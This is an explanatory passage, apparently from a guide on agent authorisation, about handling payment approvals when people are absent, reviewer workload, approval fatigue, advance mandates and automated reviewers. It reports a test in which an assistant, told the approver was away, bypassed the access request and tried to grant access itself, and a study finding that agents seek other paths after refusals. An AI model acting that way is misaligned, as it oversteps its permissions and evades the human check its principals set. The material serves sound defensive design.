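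## Running agents when people are rarely available

The finance manager took 85 minutes to approve the £5,000 payment to Example Ltd. That is reasonable for someone with other work to do, but a token for sending money should not last that long. Under Cruz's guidelines, tokens for high-risk writes last five minutes, or 15 at most, so if the approver answers after 20 minutes, the agent has an approval but its token has expired. The transaction challenge also expires after five minutes, but that doesn't limit how long the approver has to answer.

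### Saving the request instead of extending the token

The company could issue a four-hour token to cover the wait, but a thief or a manipulated agent would then have four hours to use every other permission in it. It is safer to let the token expire and save the request:

1. The authorization server saves the payment details, the agent's identity and a deadline, and gives the agent a reference number.
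2. The agent gets on with other work.
3. If the finance manager doesn't answer in time, the server asks her stand-in.
4. Once either of them approves, the server issues a fresh token for this payment only. It can last a few minutes, because only software has to act on it.
5. The accounts service rechecks any facts that may have changed during the wait, and then sends the money.
6. If nobody has approved by the deadline, the server refuses the request.

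Rechecking the facts after an approval is easy to forget. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product leader Vivek Vuppala describes a hypothetical employee, Emily, who asks an assistant for access to a customer's dashboard. After the approval, a separate service reads the details from the saved record, not from the agent. It also checks that Emily is still eligible and that the approver still has authority over the dashboard. If Emily has moved to another customer, the request goes back for review. In the Example Ltd case, the service would check that nobody has paid the invoice by hand since 15:20 and that the supplier's account is still active.

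An approver's absence can also lead an agent to look for a way around the rule. Vuppala's team saw this while testing an assistant that could file access requests. When a tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was out and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request within seconds and tried to grant the access directly. *Let the Agent Do It?*, an October 2026 study of software practitioners, similarly reports that participants' agents look for alternative paths after a refusal. The accounts service therefore has to hold back the payment however the agent asks for it. A reply such as "pending until 19:20" may also help, because it gives the agent a reason to wait.

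#### Requests made at night

If the agent requests a payment at 02:00, the four hours allowed for the manager and the finance director run out at 06:00, before either starts work. The company could count only working hours, so that the request stays open until late morning, or it could have the agent hold its requests until 09:00.

Refusing by default works for supplier payments, where a day's delay rarely does much harm, but it works badly when doing nothing is dangerous. Suppose a security agent finds at 02:00 that someone is using a stolen staff account to copy customer records. If it needs approval to delete the account and nobody answers, the copying continues until morning. The company can let the agent suspend an account without approval, since an administrator can restore it in a minute, and still require approval for deletion.

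### How many reviewers the approvals need

Stand-ins and longer deadlines help with an occasional late answer, but not with a volume of requests that nobody could handle. Take an invented company with 1,000 agents, each of which needs 60 approvals a day, at two minutes per approval:

```
1,000 agents × 60 approvals     =  60,000 approvals a day
60,000 approvals × 2 minutes    =   2,000 hours a day
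2,000 hours ÷ 8-hour shifts     =     250 people
```

Those 250 people would be enough only if they took no breaks and the requests arrived at a steady 125 a minute. If the agents work around the clock, two-thirds of the requests arrive outside any one eight-hour shift. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that consent through CIBA can't scale to the throughput of autonomous agents. A different protocol wouldn't help, because the limit is the approvers' time.

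The company could save time by having people decide faster. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured the possible downside in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They asked 80 volunteers to each approve or deny 12 requests from an agent. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send a file called `report.csv`. The auditor is an approved recipient, but the agent built the file from raw invoice rows several steps earlier.

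Each volunteer used one of four displays, with 20 people per display. The last column is only a rough estimate, based on applying the median decision times to the 60,000 approvals above.

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Reviewers for 60,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 34 |
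| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 49 |
| Details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 80 |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 69 |

The company would need about 35 fewer reviewers with the short description than with the last display, but people who used the short description approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The single statement of the effect may have helped further, but with so few participants, the difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. The participants were unpaid volunteers, and Hossain and colleagues did not preregister the analysis. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, a far higher share than real approvers would see.

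Reducing the number of requests saves more time. If each agent needs three approvals per day, and each still takes two minutes, the company needs 13 people to do 100 hours of review per day. It then has to decide how to handle each agent's other 57 daily actions.

### What people do with approval requests

Most of the data on real approvals comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask users for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published on 7 August 2026, puts the figure at 97%.

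A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless, because most requests may be harmless. Suppose two finance managers each receive 1,000 payment requests, 10 of them fraudulent. One refuses all 10 fraudulent requests and 20 legitimate ones. The other refuses 30 legitimate requests and approves all the fraudulent ones. Both managers approve 97% of requests.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, and takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely. The difference may also arise because a plan contains more to disagree with. A user can reject a plan for being clumsy but has little reason to reject a command to list the files in a folder.

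Testing whether people are paying attention requires showing them a request they should refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

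This is strong evidence that repeated prompts can become nearly useless. But the testers had no code or data of their own to lose, so developers at work might be more careful. Independent replication is also desirable, because Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing these prompts with an automated reviewer.

#### Experience and auto-approval

An Anthropic study of February 2026, which The Greek Courier reposted as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), examined how habits change in interactive use of Claude Code among people who signed up after 19 September 2025. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, auto-approval rose from 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with 750 or more. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to stop approving each step and instead intervene when something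 looks wrong. Part of the shift occurred because manual approval was the default and people needed time to change their settings.

Those settings could be very permissive. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (April 2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. Auto-approval played a part in 80 of these and uninformative prompts in 31, with some overlap. For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. These figures can't show how risky auto-approval is, because people don't file reports when it works.

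Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they gave up reviewing requests because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. The study warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of trust. Some systems use past decisions to adjust future permissions. If the accounts company did this, 50 hurried approvals from the finance manager could remove the £1,000 rule.

### Approval given in advance

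A person who won't be available later can approve some actions in advance. The £1,000 rule already includes a simple form of advance approval, since the company decided once that the agent could make smaller payments by itself.

Approving a batch is more precise. The finance manager could approve a list of 50 payments on Friday afternoon, each with its amount and account, and the agent could send them over the weekend. If she spends 20 minutes on the list, she saves 80 minutes compared with approving each payment separately at two minutes each. But a fraudulent payment is easy to miss among 49 good ones, so the list should put first-time payees and changed bank details at the top. If a payment changes after she approves the list, the service should drop it and send the rest.

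The company can also restrict when the agent may act. Cruz allows tokens with a "not before" time, which suits scheduled work. A token issued on Friday could become valid at 02:00 on Monday, although a service that applies the recommended five-minute tolerance for clock differences would accept it from 01:55. The company also needs a way to cancel the token over the weekend. Cruz's rules for rapid revocation require every service to stop accepting a revoked token within 60 seconds.

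#### Payment mandates

Shopping agents need more flexible advance approval, because the user may not know which shop will have the goods or at what price. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) handles this with signed mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys, and a payment mandate covers how much it pays and from which card or account. Each has an open form, which sets limits, and a closed form, which describes the final purchase.

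Suppose the finance manager wants 20 monitors for a new office and is about to go on holiday:

1. She approves an open checkout mandate for 20 monitors and an open payment mandate for up to £4,000 on the company card.
2. On Sunday the agent finds a shop that sells suitable monitors at £185 each, or £3,700 in total.
3. The agent fills in and approves a closed checkout mandate for that basket and a closed payment mandate for £3,700.
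4. The card network and the other parties to the payment verify the payment mandate, and the merchant's payment processor returns a signed receipt.

If the manager were at her desk, she would see the £3,700 basket and approve the closed mandates herself. According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the shopping agent writes the payment mandate, and a component called the trusted surface displays it to the user. The manager therefore depends on that display to show her the real limits.

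Verifiers receive closed mandates whether or not the user was present, so a closed mandate alone doesn't establish that a person saw the final purchase. A service that requires a person's approval has to check whether the user or the agent authorised the purchase.

Google has since given the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* reports that version 0.2 introduced these "Human Not Present" payments.

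Mastercard's Verifiable Intent makes a similar distinction. According to a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, the user signs the final checkout and payment values in immediate mode and signs limits in autonomous mode, in both cases with a key on their device. An immediate approval lasts about 15 minutes, while an autonomous one lasts between 24 hours and 30 days. The autonomous approval is also tied to the agent's key, but an agent misled by hidden instructions could still have up to 30 days to spend within the limits.

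Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* says that merchants can use the signed information to judge whether an autonomous purchase needs additional confirmation. A merchant that asks for confirmation may get no answer, because the user chose autonomous purchasing in order to be absent. The merchant must then decide whether to hold the goods or cancel the order. Limits on total spending are also hard to enforce, since no single merchant sees every purchase. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes a proposal for a shared service that would track each mandate's status.

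| Advance approval | What the person agrees to | What the agent can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | Payments up to £1,000 | Pay any supplier within the limit, repeatedly unless the rule also caps the total |
| Batch | 50 listed payments | Send those 50, once each |
| Time window | A permission that starts at 02:00 on Monday | Use the permission from then until it expires |
| AP2, user present | One final purchase | Complete that purchase |
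| AP2, user absent | Limits on goods and payment | Choose the shop, basket and price within the limits, and approve the final mandates |
| Verifiable Intent, immediate | Final checkout and payment values | Complete that purchase within about 15 minutes |
| Verifiable Intent, autonomous | Limits tied to the agent's key | Buy within the limits for up to 30 days |

None of the approvals based on limits would satisfy the company's £1,000 rule, which requires a finance manager to approve a specific amount and account, with her approval lapsing after 30 minutes. To accept a mandate for the monitors, the company has to add an exception to the rule. Without one, the accounts service should refuse the £3,700 payment.

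#### Whether people will decide in advance

Advance approval saves time only if people are willing to commit to decisions beforehand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to decide on every action. In the second group, a model let some actions through and passed the rest to the participant. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

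The people who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. They saw fewer prompts than those who were asked about every action, an average of 10.9 instead of 18, but after statistical adjustment, their rate of blocking the seven excessive actions was 20 percentage points lower. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule, so the rules themselves weren't the main cause of the lower blocking rate.

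Yan's results don't show why people who had written rules were more lenient when a prompt appeared. They may have assumed that their rules already covered anything serious. Yan also counted an action as excessive if the task didn't call for it, whether or not it did harm. All 31 rule-writers who were asked let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, a call many people would consider helpful. Yan added participants to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

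This suggests that the accounts company should set the limits itself, since individuals asked to write their own may put off the decision. It also suggests that any prompt the rules don't resolve still needs to be read carefully.

### Reviewing actions afterwards

When an action is easy to undo, the agent can go ahead and a person can check it later. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, allows edits to files inside a project without any check because developers can review and reverse them through version control. Similarly, a clerk can delete a bad payment draft from the accounts agent.

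A person who checks an agent's work later may miss its mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six small tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden mistake but passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden mistakes with usable results. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

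Participants who found the mistake spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, while those who missed it spent 5.8. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the mistakes and beginners 17%, but people who had used AI agents more did no better than others. The share of mistakes caught rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their results. Feedback may have helped, but practice could also explain the improvement.

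The invented company could not check all 60,000 of its daily actions at ten minutes each. Checking a random 2% would take 200 hours a day, or 25 people. That sample would be enough to notice an agent that enters the wrong tax code on every third invoice, but it would have only a 2% chance of including a single large fraud. If reviewers also missed mistakes as often as these participants did, the chance of catching the fraud would fall below 1%. Large and irreversible actions therefore still need a check before they run.

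### Automated reviewers

Software doesn't get tired, so it can check every action before the agent takes it. In Claude Code's auto mode, a language model does the checking. It reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. It also doesn't read the web pages and files the agent has opened, because they may contain hidden instructions. A quick check flags suspicious actions, and a slower one then examines only those.

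In Anthropic's early tests, this process wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. Often it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

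The later version did much better than the 1,053 testers on the same dangerous commands:

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding these testers to the automated reviewer would have caught only six more commands, but the testers were clicking through prompts. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure and still recommends that users check changes to it themselves.

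An automated reviewer, however accurate, does not meet a condition that requires a person. The £1,000 rule requires a finance manager's approval, but the transaction challenge also accepts approval from software, so a model could approve these payments instead. The company should therefore configure its authorization server to require a person's approval for them.

An automated reviewer can still save the manager time. It can reject payments with an obvious fault, such as a duplicate invoice number, before they reach her, and point out unusual details in the rest. The company would let the reviewer refuse payments above £1,000 but never release them. Auto mode also has a sensible rule for repeated refusals. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it asks the user, and if the agent is running with nobody to ask, it ends the process.

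Even a perfect automated reviewer can't help if people approve whatever it sends them. In Yan's study, the model sent all seven excessive actions to the participants, who approved them 46% of the time.

### Fewer approvals, or mandatory ones

The evidence from Claude Code suggests that agents should ask for approval less often. The testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the prompts mounted up, and many users switched the prompts off altogether. *Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026) reports that the company similarly wants policymakers to focus on making intervention possible rather than imposing rigid controls. Anthropic has an interest in this view because it sells agents that are more useful with fewer interruptions, but its figures on fatigue match what practitioners report elsewhere.

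Intervention, however, only works if there is time for it. A developer who sees an agent editing the wrong file can stop it and restore the file, but the £5,000 may reach a fraudster's account before anyone has looked at the screen. For a payment like this, mandatory approval is a person's last chance to prevent the loss.

Oversight also depends on who can switch the prompts off. Claude Code users could loosen their own settings, and 43% of active command-line users had created rules that Anthropic considers nearly equivalent to allowing any command. If the company puts the £1,000 condition in a signed token, a clerk can't remove it to save time. The law requires some checks, such as the two-person check in Article 14, so the company can't drop them either.

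Reviewing individual actions can still stop some harmful ones. In Yan's study, people who had to review every action blocked 60% of the excessive ones. Anthropic's testers caught only 14% of dangerous commands. The studies differ too much for a direct comparison, but their differences may help explain the gap. Yan's participants saw 18 requests in plain language and had reason to refuse more than a third of them, while Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many routine ones.

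A mandatory approval is therefore most likely to work when it is rare, covers actions that are hard to undo, and describes them in words the approver understands. The company can start by working out how many requests its approvers have time to check. If the finance manager has 100 minutes a day and needs five to check an invoice properly, she can handle 20 requests. If she gets 60 under the £1,000 threshold, the company needs two more approvers or a higher threshold. Raising the threshold to £3,000 might cut the number to 20, but the agent could then send any payment between £1,000 and £3,000 without approval. Before deciding, the company can look up how many such payments it made last year and how many were mistakes.
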